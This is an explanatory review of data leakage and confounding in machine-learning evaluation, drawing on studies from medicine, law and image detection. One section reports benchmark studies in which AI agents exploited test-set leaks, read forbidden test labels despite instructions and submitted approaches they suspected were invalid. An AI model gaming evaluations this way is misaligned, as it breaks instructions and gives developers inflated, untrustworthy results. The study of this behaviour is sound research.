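Normalising a feature usually means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If developers compute these from all the data, the test cases slightly affect the scale of the training data. No labels leak this way, and with thousands of similar cases the effect is usually tiny. Muandet and Vreeken allow some steps before the split if those steps ignore the labels, such as keeping the features that vary most. Kapoor and Narayanan are stricter and count any pre-processing on the full dataset as leakage. The strict rule is easier to follow, and the rerun takes little work, since developers only have to compute the averages and standard deviations from the training cases alone and apply them to the test cases.

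Imputation, or filling in missing values, can leak much more. If the method uses the label to guess a missing value, the filled-in value carries information about that label. Kapoor and Narayanan looked at four political science papers in which complex models seemed to predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. One team imputed the training and test data together, and two others misused an already imputed dataset. The fourth used features that were proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better in any of the four papers.

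### Oversampling rare cases

When one class is rare, developers often add artificial examples of it so that it has enough influence on training. SMOTE, the best-known method, creates a new case at a random point between a real rare case and one of its nearest rare neighbours. Adding artificial cases is legitimate within the training set, but if developers do it before splitting the data, artificial cases that closely resemble the test cases end up in the training set, and others end up in the test set.

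Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, showed how oversampling before splitting the data can inflate a classifier's score. They used 10,000 cases with five random features and random labels, 10% of them positive. The AUROC was 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before the split, 0.48 when they applied it after, and 0.49 without SMOTE.

They suspected this fault in 11 studies that predicted preterm birth from electrohysterograms, recordings of the womb's electrical activity. All 11 used the same public dataset of 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended in preterm birth. Balancing the classes in this dataset takes 224 artificial preterm cases, about six for each real one. In a test set drawn afterwards, around 85% of the preterm cases would therefore be artificial.

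Vandewiele and colleagues rebuilt the studies' features and classifiers, then tried oversampling before and after the split. These are the AUROCs for the six studies that reported one for the whole dataset:

| Classifier and year of the study | Reported | Rebuilt, oversampling before the split | Rebuilt, oversampling after the split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine, 2013 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
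| AdaBoost, 2015 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Random forest, 2015 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Support vector machine, 2016 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Neural network, 2016 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis, 2018 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 |

The corrected AUROCs for all 11 studies ranged from 0.47 to 0.62. Trying 19 oversampling methods and tuning their settings raised the best result to only 0.65. The team worked from published descriptions and had to fill in some details, so its versions may differ slightly from the originals. But it came close to the reported scores only when it oversampled first, and small differences in the features are very unlikely to explain gaps this large.

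A reader can sometimes detect this fault from the published numbers alone. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) develops this idea and applies it to the preterm-birth papers. Suppose a paper reports a recall of 96%, a specificity (the share of negative cases correctly identified) of 90% and an accuracy of 93%. On the original 38 preterm and 262 term births, those rates would give an accuracy of (38 × 96% + 262 × 90%) / 300, or 90.8%. A test set with equal classes would give the reported 93%, which suggests that the researchers oversampled before the split. The full method also has to allow for rounding and for averaging across folds.

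### Repeated tuning on the test set

Information about the test set can reach a classifier even if no test case enters the training data. Each time developers check the test score to decide what to change, they learn something about the test labels.

In an extreme case, test scores can reveal many of the test labels to someone who never looks at the inputs. Suppose someone submits 1,000 lists of random answers for a test set of 1,000 cases, half of them positive. They flip every answer in each list that scores below 50%, then answer each case by a majority vote of the lists. Each list now beats chance by only about 1.3 percentage points on average, but the vote will be right on about 79% of the test cases. With k lists and n cases, the expected accuracy is roughly Φ(0.8 × √(k/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method offers no way to predict a new case.

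Keeping whichever changes raise the test score is a milder form of leakage. *Clever Methods of Overfitting* calls a broader form of this problem "human-loop overfitting", because the person making the choices is part of the learning process. It is hard to spot in a finished paper, which may describe only the version that scored best.

Developers can expose this leakage by freezing the classifier and scoring it once on cases that nobody has used. If there are too few such cases, they can use nested cross-validation. An inner loop chooses the settings using only the training part of each fold, and an outer loop scores the result on the part held out. The estimate is reliable only if the inner loop includes every choice that depended on the labels, including those a person made.

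### Training a classifier to tell training rows from test rows

Another check is to replace the original labels with "training" and "test" and see whether a new classifier can predict which set a row came from. If the two sets are alike, its cross-validated AUROC will be about 0.5. If the AUROC is much higher, the features that the classifier relies on show how the sets differ. The sets may be from different years, for instance, or someone may have saved the test images in another format.

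Leakage can still be present when a classifier trained to tell training rows from test rows has an AUROC of 0.5. If segments of the same recordings are split at random, the two sets look the same because every recording is in both. Training a classifier to predict which patient or recording each row came from is more informative in this case. If it can do so easily, the original classifier could have memorised its sources. When the split is grouped by source, the training-versus-test check must also keep all rows from a source in the same fold. Otherwise it will score well by learning which recordings went where.

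### Leakage in experiments run by AI agents

Language-model agents can now run whole machine learning experiments by writing code, reading the score and trying again. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested whether such agents exploit leaks when they find them. They created three kinds of task, each with 50 numerical features and between 100 and 100,000 rows:

- In the entity-overlap task, many rows come from the same entity, such as a user or a device. The number to predict is a learnable function of the features plus a fixed offset for that entity and some noise. Because the same entities are in the training and public test data, an agent can look up the offset by averaging the entity's training values.
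- In the near-duplicate task, every public test row has near-copies in the training set with exactly the same value to predict, so copying that value beats any honest model.
- In the no-signal task, the features are noise and the labels are coin flips. An accuracy consistently above 50% can only come from fitting the public test labels.

The agents tried to maximize their public score, while the researchers kept a second test set without the flaws. Two language models then used the code, the logs and both scores to judge whether each final solution relied on a flaw.

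The judges found exploitation in 57% of runs, ranging from 21% for Kimi K2.5 to 76% for Claude Opus 4.6. Kimi's figure is low partly because it often logged no experiments. By task, the rate was 83% on entity overlap, 73% on near-duplicates and 16% on no-signal. On the no-signal task, agents frequently read the test labels to compare candidate models, although the instructions forbade it, but the judges counted this as exploitation only if it affected the submitted solution.

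The gains disappeared on the held-out data. In the no-signal task, accuracy fell by a median of 25 percentage points for solutions judged exploitative and 0.5 points for the rest. In the other two tasks, every exploitative solution had a larger prediction error on the held-out set. The judges had seen these scores, so the gap does not independently confirm their verdicts. However, the researchers had designed the tasks so that exploiting a flaw would produce this pattern.

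How much these rates count against the agents depends on what they were supposed to do. Without an instruction about new entities, using an entity's past values is a reasonable way to improve the public score, and it would be good practice if the same entities appeared in real use. But in half the runs, the prompt warned against entity overlap, duplicates and similar shortcuts, and the exploitation rate was still 54%, compared with 60% without the warning. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment did not help either. Another language model read the runs that both judges had flagged and found that six of the seven agents showed some awareness of the shortcut in at least 88% of their flagged runs. In 35% of its flagged runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether its approach was valid but still submitted it.

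Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found a less direct leak in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research and write papers. To test for peeking, they randomly flipped 20 or 30% of the test labels, which capped the accuracy possible without peeking at 80 or 70%. Neither system peeked at the test data. But both could see the test scores when choosing which experiments to report, and they favoured experiments that did well on the test set even if the training or validation results were weak. Their selection step therefore repeatedly tunes on the test set.

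An agent that can see test scores may be influenced by them even if it is told not to use them. *ASIA* (2026) describes an agent that builds mathematical models of physical systems from measurements. Its developers logged test performance to monitor progress and told the agent not to use it, but they acknowledge that the scores may have influenced its reasoning. The simplest solution is to hide the scores from the agent.

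Such faults are hard to detect from the finished paper alone. Luo and colleagues had a language model check the systems' output for methodological problems. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

Agents can also bring in test information from outside the dataset. Developers often test them on past machine learning competitions, whose winning solutions are public. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) points out that some agents use advice collected from the same competition websites, and that developers typically don't report whether they removed material about the test tasks. It recommends using only advice from competitions that the test task could not have influenced. An agent with web access may also find the answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research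 Agents* (2026) concludes that such leaks account for at least part of the strong benchmark results of agents that search the web.

The language model inside an agent may also have seen the test questions during training. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), accuracy fell by up to 8% when researchers faithfully re-created a popular maths benchmark with new questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more direct sign of leakage on 20 benchmarks. Some base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants, reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for those questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking.

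## Inputs that contain the answer

Target leakage occurs when an input feature contains the label or dates from after it. For example, a classifier that predicts which patients will need intensive care might be given a column recording who was on a ventilator. Separating the training and test sets perfectly does not help, because the column is in both. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) therefore treats such features as a fault in a study's design, independent of how the researchers evaluate the model. The score falls only when the classifier is used on new patients, for whom the column is still empty.

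### The time-of-prediction rule

In *Leakage in data mining* (2012), Kaufman and colleagues tested for leakage by whether a feature is legitimate to use. In practice, a feature is legitimate only if the model's user would know its value when making the prediction.

To apply the rule, developers first fix the moment of prediction, t. They then give every value a timestamp a, the time it became available, and keep only values with a ≤ t. This can be much later than the event the value describes. Suppose a hospital wants to predict, at 8 a.m. on the second day of a stay, whether the patient will die there:

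| Feature | Time it refers to | Time it entered the record | Usable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood pressure | Day 1, 14:00 | Day 1, 14:05 | Yes |
| Result of a blood culture | Day 1, 15:00 | Day 3 | No |
| Diabetes code from an earlier stay | Last year | Last year | Yes |
| Diagnosis code for this stay | Day 1 | Day 9, after discharge | No |

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, recommend using the time when the record system stored a value, because other dates can mislead. For instance, under US coding rules, staff add the flag that marks a diagnosis as "present on admission" after they have coded the diagnoses, so the flag is less safe than it looks.

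Automated tests can find some violations of the rule. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), a system for detecting money laundering, used such tests and found faults that reviewers had missed.

Looking for columns that predict the label suspiciously well is a less reliable way to find leakage. When Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) built *PaMIR*, a collection of 19 public datasets on loan defaults, they at first dropped any column with an AUROC above 0.95 on its own. In the lender Bondora's records, this rule would have removed only one of the 31 columns that postdate the outcome. The other 30 together predicted default with an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.768 for the 46 columns known at the time of application.

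A classifier's score can stay high after the variables that leak the answer are removed. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) describes a model of student dropout with an F1 and AUROC of 1.00 in every fold. The researchers took this as a sign of leakage and removed the offending variables, but the F1 was still about 0.94.

### Copies of the label

The simplest leaking feature restates the label, as the subject field does in the fake-news corpus audited later. A less obvious copy appeared in a loan dataset that Liashkov and colleagues rejected, where a credit score was missing exactly when the borrower had defaulted. Pre-processing can also write the label into the data, as normalisation did with cancer type in a study covered later.

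Two public autism datasets show what happens when the label is itself a calculation from the inputs. Both contain answers to ten-question screening questionnaires, and earlier studies reported accuracies above 95% on them. Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026), in *Label leakage unmasked*, found that the label was no independent diagnosis. In the toddler data, all 728 children who scored above 3 are positive and all 326 others are negative. In the data on older people, every positive case scored at least 6, though so did 1,076 negative ones. The researchers merged the datasets and compared three sets of features:

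| Features | Best AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Total score, answers and demographics | 1.000 |
| Answers and demographics | 0.946 |
| Demographics only | 0.766 |

Dropping the total is not enough, because a classifier can approximate it from the answers. Even 0.766 is inflated, because a classifier can infer from a person's age which dataset the record came from, and therefore the base rate. About 69% of the toddlers are positive, compared with about 30% of the older group.

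Chronic kidney disease raises a similar problem because doctors diagnose it partly from the level of creatinine in the blood. According to *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026), direct measures of the disease and close proxies for them are together enough for near-perfect scores, even without information from the future. A model that uses them may reproduce the diagnosis correctly, but that doesn't show it can predict the disease early.

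### Consequences of the label

A feature can also leak because the outcome causes it. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, criticised a model that predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year, with an AUROC of 0.870. Five of its six most important features were common drugs for high blood pressure, so the model may have identified people who already had the condition but no recorded diagnosis.

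The critics asked for a new score without the drugs, and used other data to show how much one such feature can matter. They predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care, with and without mechanical ventilation as a feature. Ventilation usually starts after a patient has entered intensive care. Removing it lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.64 and precision from 49% to 17%.

The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used to warn of sepsis, is a harder case. Its first version counted antibiotics among its predictors, and doctors who suspect sepsis order antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested it on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan:

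| Predictions included | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those also before any order suggesting that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 |

These orders were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate tests, and in 85% of sepsis cases at least one was placed before the patient met the criteria. Some of the last drop may be because little has been recorded early in a stay.

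The redesigned second version did much better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems, and 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so their results are not strictly comparable, but useful prediction is evidently possible even when the early record contains little data.

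An alert based on an antibiotic order gives the doctor no new information, even though the order passes the time-of-prediction rule because it is already in the record when the model uses it. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that to avoid leakage, developers should consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of the predictions as well as applying a "no time machine" rule.

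### Later information in earlier records

A column that describes something known in advance can still leak the answer if someone has since updated it. Elder Research's *It is a Mistake to Accept Leaks from the Future* (2016) explains that company data warehouses generally hold the best information to date on each customer and can't easily reproduce what the company knew earlier. The consultancy advises clients to date-stamp records and regularly archive the full collection.

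In a set of US small-business loans that Liashkov and colleagues examined, for example, loans whose recorded term was a multiple of 12 months had a default rate of 3.6%, compared with 87.7% for all others. Whether the term is divisible by 12 predicts default with an AUROC of 0.932. Loans that ran their full course lasted a whole number of years, so the field probably shows how long each loan actually ran, rather than the length agreed at signing.

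Hospital diagnosis codes have the same fault. Ramadan and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, to predict which patients would die during their stay. Their logistic regression used only the diagnosis codes for that stay, yet it had an AUROC of 0.976 and beat published models that also used many other features. Cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. The hospital finalised these codes only after discharge, and the database's documentation warns against using them this way. Even so, 37 (40%) of 92 published studies that predicted events within a stay from MIMIC data used the codes.

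Repeated diagnosis codes can cause a subtler error. A patient who attempted suicide once may receive the same code again at later visits. If researchers treat the later code as a new attempt, a feature for "previous attempt" refers to the same event they are trying to predict. *Determining Distinct Suicide Attempts From Recurrent Electronic Health Record Codes* proposes using the clinical setting and the time between codes to distinguish new attempts from repeats.

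### What time-ordered splits miss

Time-ordered splits, recommended earlier for classifiers that predict future events, keep a model from learning about the test period in advance. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, warns that random splits of time series tend to give overoptimistic scores because they allow this.

A time-ordered split does not remove target leakage, because the leaking column is filled in both before and after the split date. Ramadan and colleagues split their data by admission date and kept each patient on one side of the split, and the AUROC was still 0.976. The blood pressure model's developers also tested it on later data, from the following year.

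The split can also be unrealistic when labels take time to arrive. Liashkov and colleagues describe a benchmark that trains on loans issued before 2016 and tests on loans issued in 2016. A loan from December 2015 would not yet have defaulted or been repaid when the test period began, so a real lender couldn't have trained on its outcome. If outcomes take three years to settle, the training loans should have been issued at least three years before the test period.

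A stronger check is to run the model live, save each prediction and score it once the outcome is known. Any column that staff fill in later will be blank when the model makes its prediction. This check still would not expose the problem with antibiotics, because doctors order them before that point.

### How tribunal judgments reveal their outcomes

Text can leak the label even when no separate field contains it. Researchers who try to predict court decisions usually work from published judgments, because they rarely have access to the documents filed beforehand. But judges write these after deciding the case, and may select and phrase the facts to support the decision.

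Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured the effect in 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which contain 33,158 separate claims, such as unfair dismissal or unpaid wages. The task was to predict whether the claimant won, lost or had some other result, such as a postponement. The input was a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, which language models extracted from the judgment. The prompt for the summaries was designed to exclude the outcome, but hints could still get through.

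A language model labelled the 32,030 training claims, and a human expert with the full judgments labelled the 1,128 test claims. All claims from the same judgment went into the same split. The best classifiers had a macro-F1 of about 0.62, compared with about 0.51 for two law PhD students who saw the same inputs.

The students also marked each test claim whose text revealed the outcome. Watson and colleagues counted a claim as leaky if at least one student had marked it, and as clean otherwise. By this definition, 289 claims (26%) were leaky. All but one of the standard classifiers did better on the leaky claims than on the clean ones. The exception used only single words, so it could not recognise phrases such as "was unfairly dismissed".

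Leaky claims might be easier to classify for other reasons, so the team also tested the phrases directly. The best of their easily interpretable classifiers used 5,000 three-word phrases. DeepSeek, a language model, flagged 200 of these, including "respondents failed to", as explicitly or implicitly revealing the outcome.

A law professor and a law PhD candidate then judged 30 of the phrases without seeing DeepSeek's answers. They agreed with each other on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on only 53%, close to the 50% expected from random yes-or-no answers. Watson and colleagues argue that the list is still good enough for their experiments, because it only has to contain many revealing phrases.

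| Version of the phrase classifier | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- |
| All 5,000 phrases | 0.623 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 0.561 |
| Trained on all phrases, flagged ones removed from the test texts | 0.609 |
| Retrained without the flagged phrases | 0.616 |

A classifier could outscore the students using the flagged phrases alone, but removing those phrases before training lowered performance by less than one percentage point. On 1,128 claims, a difference that small could easily be chance. Watson and colleagues conclude that classifiers use giveaways when these are available but can also find useful signal without them.

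This may be too optimistic, because if the list missed many giveaways, the retrained classifier could have relied on those instead. Some flagged phrases may also be legitimate. For example, "unauthorised deduction from" strongly predicted a win, but it resembles the name of a type of claim, which the claimant would know before the hearing.

Using documents written before the decision would give a clearer answer. Watson and colleagues cite an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights in which performance fell when researchers switched to such documents. That drop is also ambiguous, because these documents may lack legally relevant facts as well as hints about the outcome.

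### Language models that already know the outcome

Even when the input text doesn't reveal the outcome, a language model may have learned it during training. Watson and colleagues warn that the training data may have included a published judgment, or later commentary and related cases, a problem known as look-ahead bias. In their experiment, DeepSeek had a macro-F1 of only 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with five, so there is no sign that memory helped it much. Full case texts with names and dates might have triggered more recall than the short summaries they used.

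The time-of-prediction rule therefore has to cover the model as well as its inputs. Suppose researchers ask a model trained on text up to mid-2025 to "predict" which companies went bankrupt in 2024. Even if they show it only documents from 2023, it may reproduce answers from its training text. That would inflate the score, as duplicated test cases do, but it cannot help the model predict events after its training period.

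Comparing a model's accuracy on cases from before and after the end of its training data is a useful check, provided the two sets of cases are similar. Telling the model to ignore information from its training data is a weak safeguard, since researchers can't easily verify that it has done so. The safest test is to record its predictions about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the results.

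## Confounding from how the classes were collected

A dataset can mislead if its positive and negative cases came from different places, times or machines, even if it has no duplicates and no features from the future. The scanners in the hip fracture study were a confound of this kind.

### How much the source of a case reveals

Suppose a dataset contains 500 positive and 500 negative patients. Hospital A supplied 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives, and hospital B supplied the rest.

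| | Positive | Negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital A | 450 | 50 |
| Hospital B | 50 | 450 |

A classifier that recognises only the hospital can label everyone at A positive and everyone at B negative. It labels 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly, so its accuracy is 90% and its AUROC is 0.90. But within each hospital its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives every patient the same label. At a third hospital with equal numbers of positive and negative patients, it would be right half the time.

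Measuring accuracy at one hospital doesn't reveal the problem. At hospital A, labeling every patient "positive" is correct for 450 of 500, which is again 90%. Detecting it requires a measure that doesn't depend on the base rate, such as AUROC, calculated separately for each hospital.

A strong confound can also keep a classifier from learning a real signal. Suppose the X-rays show a sign of the disease in 70% of positives and 30% of negatives, at both hospitals. For a patient at hospital A without the sign, the odds of disease are still 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9 to 1. The most accurate rule therefore uses only the hospital. Using both raises the AUROC only from 0.90 to 0.94, so a learning algorithm gains little from finding the sign.

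Ordinary cross-validation repeats the error because it draws every fold from the same pool. The training and test parts have roughly the same mix of hospitals, so a rule based on the hospital works equally well in both. Keeping each patient's data on one side of the split doesn't fix this, and adding more patients from the same two hospitals makes the 90% estimate more precise but no less misleading.

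### Batch effects in gene and brain data

Biologists call a systematic difference between samples processed at different times or under different conditions, such as by different technicians, a batch effect. In *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) simulated how these differences affect cross-validation. They took real gene-expression measurements from a cancer trial, divided the samples into two equal groups, and added an artificial batch effect. In one set of simulations, no gene truly differed between the groups, so no classifier could do better than chance on new data.

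The classifiers' error on new data was close to 50% throughout. The cross-validated error was also close to 50% when both batches had the same mix of the two groups, but it fell as groups and batches aligned more closely, and reached 0% when each group had its own batch. The team had chosen genes and settings inside nested cross-validation, so the perfect score did not come from the selection errors described earlier.

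In other simulations, where some genes truly differed between the groups, mild confounding caused no visible bias. Under strong confounding, however, the classifiers increasingly relied on genes that reflected only the batch.

*ADHD diagnosis from multiple data sources with batch effects* (Olivetti, Greiner and Avesani, 2012) found a similar problem in real data. The researchers used brain scans and other information from 923 children and young adults at eight research centres. About 62% were controls without ADHD, but that share ranged from 51% to 92% across centres. Some participants had several recordings, and the researchers treated each one as a separate case. The table shows their best-scoring combination of data sources, with balanced accuracy (one minus the balanced error rate) calculated from the counts they report.

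| Evaluation | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random split of recordings | 80% | 78% |
| Each person on one side of the split | 67% | 64% |
| Each centre in turn as the test set | 50% | 46% |

The first drop reflects repeated recordings of the same people, and the second reflects differences between centres. The researchers had given this classifier explicit codes for the person and the centre, which partly explains the size of the fall. Those codes alone gave 64% accuracy when all of a person's recordings were on the same side of the split.

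The scans also seem to have carried some information about the centre. The best single brain measure was 65% accurate with a split by person but only 56% with a split by centre, which is worse than always answering "control". Olivetti and colleagues caution that the scans may still contain information about ADHD that another method could find.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

In the worst case, all the positives come from one source and all the negatives from another, so a classifier can score perfectly by recognising the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that many published COVID-19 classifiers had learned from such data. They trained a similar classifier on 408 positive X-rays, gathered from scientific figures and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital.

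They also trained one on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, expecting fewer confounds because the same research team had published both classes. However, the negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods. DeGrave and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Training data | New images from the same sources | Images from the other dataset |
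| --- | --- | --- |
| Figures, websites and a US hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Differences in how the two datasets defined a positive case do not seem to fully explain the drop. Images in scientific figures probably show clear signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop persisted when the team relabelled the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. It also appeared in simpler models.

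The classifiers relied partly on the letters that mark the left or right side of the body and on the position of the shoulders, both of which differed between the sources. Swapping those letters between a positive and a negative image changed the classifiers' output much more than swapping random patches of the same size.

Some other early datasets took their negatives from a collection of young children's X-rays. Since the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults, a classifier could score well by recognising a child's chest.

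Before training a classifier, developers can test whether the classes differ in specific properties. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used models that each detect one image property, and found that sharpness and contrast differed between the classes in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Even if these tests find no differences, the classes may still differ in properties that weren't tested. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* adds that collecting more data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts.

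### File formats in AI-generated image detection

Detectors of AI-generated images often train on real and generated images saved in different file formats. Most photographs are JPEGs, which discard fine detail to save space, while researchers usually save generated images as PNGs, which preserve every pixel exactly. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) examined six common datasets. In all six, the generated images were PNGs and all or most of the real ones had been JPEG-compressed.

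They trained detectors on GenImage, a large benchmark with images from eight generators. When they compressed the generated test images, the detectors called many more of them real. That result is ambiguous, because compression might have erased traces left by the generator. They therefore also tested one detector on real photographs saved as PNGs, and then compressed those:

| Format of the real photographs | Share correctly classified as real |
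| --- | --- |
| PNG | 80.5% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100% |

A real photograph has no generator traces for compression to erase, so the detector must have been using compression itself as a sign that an image was real.

Image size was another confound, because each generator produced images of a fixed size while the photographs varied. Detectors that shrink every image to 224 × 224 pixels can pick up traces of how much each image was shrunk. Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors made more mistakes on real photographs when these were about the same size as the generated images in the training data.

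For two types of detector, removing both confounds raised accuracy by more than 11 percentage points on images from generators not used in training. The confounds had inflated scores on the generators used in training and kept the detectors from learning features that also work on others.

The problem persists in recent work. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.9961 for one detector on a collection where the real and generated images had different JPEG settings. Anyone could have separated the two classes from the file headers alone. The paper acknowledges that its results don't show how much of the score comes from traces of the generator.

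Format differences can also distort tests of robustness. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) describes a detector whose AUROC rose by 0.022 under heavy compression, as if compression made generated images easier to spot. When the researchers first saved all the images at the same JPEG quality, the rise halved to 0.011, and most of what remained came from a single generator. The detectors' ranking did not change.

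Researchers now often give both classes the same treatment. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) compresses the generated images to about the same quality as the real ones, and *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) saves every image using the same JPEG procedure. This removes the obvious difference in compression but may leave subtler ones. For example, a photograph that was already a JPEG has now been compressed twice, and a generated image only once.

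Correcting for one image format may not protect against another. *BIAS-ID* (2026) measured how far changes such as compression shift a detector's output, and found that three detectors were notably more sensitive to WebP than to JPEG. It also found that a detector can be unbiased, in that such changes don't shift its output, and still be poor at telling real images from generated ones.

### Matching on the confound

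To match on a confound, researchers select equal numbers of positives and negatives at each of its values. In the example with two hospitals, they would keep 50 positives and 50 negatives from each. A classifier that used only the hospital would then be 50% accurate, but the researchers would have discarded 800 of the 1,000 patients. If each hospital had supplied only one class, matching would be impossible.

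In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) used matching to test whether classifiers could detect COVID-19 from recordings of speech, coughs and breathing. They counted 93 earlier papers reporting evidence that such detection could work, 44 of them with scores above 0.90. Their own dataset had recordings from 67,842 people in England, of whom 23,514 had tested positive.

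Recruitment had created a confound. Many volunteers came from the national testing service, where most people took a test because they had symptoms. Others came from a survey that tested a random sample of the population. The researchers estimate that recruitment based on symptoms raises the correlation between symptoms and infection to 0.66, compared with 0.15 in a general population where 2% are infected. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting any audible symptom, including ones unrelated to COVID-19.

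The matched test set had 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, balanced on age, gender, recruitment channel and six variables for symptoms and asthma.

| Test | AUROC | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random split by participant | 0.846 | 0.838–0.854 |
| Matched test set | 0.619 | 0.594–0.644 |
| Matched training and test sets | 0.635 | 0.610–0.660 |

Matching balances only the variables that researchers recorded and chose to match on. The remaining 0.62 could reflect a real acoustic sign of infection, but it could also come from unreported symptoms or from where people made their recordings. Two exploratory analyses suggested that unmeasured confounds explained part of it, but they were not conclusive.

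Matching can also remove real signal. COVID-19 causes coughing, so an audible cough is evidence of infection, and matching on coughs discards that evidence. Coppock and colleagues did this deliberately because they wanted to know what audio adds to a questionnaire, which is an easier way to find out whether someone has a cough. The matched score is too strict a test of the weaker claim that recordings contain information about infection.

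They therefore also built a test set to resemble the general population, in which 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. On this set, audio alone had an AUROC of 0.733, a model using symptoms and demographic data had 0.757, and the two combined had 0.787. A single yes-or-no question about symptoms would have an AUROC of (0.65 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.725, almost as high as the audio classifier's.

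Which variables to match on depends on the claim and on what causes what. Matching is safe on a variable that only influenced who entered the dataset, such as the recruitment channel. Matching on a consequence of the disease is safe only if the claim is that the classifier adds information beyond that consequence. Coughing was both a consequence of the disease and a reason for recruitment, so neither the matched nor the unmatched score cleanly measures the real signal.

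### Splitting by site

Holding out each site in turn, as in the ADHD study, requires no list of possible confounds and keeps all the data. The classifier is trained without any data from the test site, so it can't have learned that site's base rate.

Testing on a held-out site fails if every site has the same confound. If all hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, for instance, traces of that machine will predict disease at the held-out hospital too. Holding out a source also doesn't work when each source has only one class. With the COVID-19 data, holding out either source would leave a training set with no positives or no negatives.

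The number of sites limits how much the test can show. The ADHD study had 923 participants but only eight centres, so it provides eight examples of how the classifier performs at a new site.

A classifier can also score poorly at a held-out site when the signal is real. It was trained on data in which the site predicted the label, so it may have relied on site differences instead of a weaker real pattern. As with the image detectors, removing the confound from the training data might improve performance at new sites.

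### Statistical adjustment

Researchers can also try to subtract the confound's effect from the features. ComBat, a standard method for gene data, estimates how each batch shifts and stretches each gene's values and then reverses the change. Soneson and colleagues found that ComBat produced better classifiers when confounding was mild and some genes really differed between the groups. With stronger confounding, cross-validation still overestimated performance. They had set ComBat to preserve differences between the groups, which also preserves part of the batch effect when batch and group overlap.

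When each group had its own batch, ComBat could not be set to preserve group differences, and the bias reversed. ComBat made each gene's average equal in the two groups across the whole training dataset, including the held-out cases. If a gene was by chance higher in group 2 among the cases used for training, it had to be lower in group 2 among the held-out cases. The classifier therefore got many held-out cases wrong, even when the data contained a real signal.

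Adjustment can also go too far in milder cases. In *BERNN*, Pelletier, Leclercq and colleagues (2024) compared correction methods on five datasets of molecular measurements. The methods that removed the most batch variation were not always the best for classification, and overcorrection erased some biological differences. Pelletier and colleagues recommend judging a method by how well the classifier does on batches left out of the training data.

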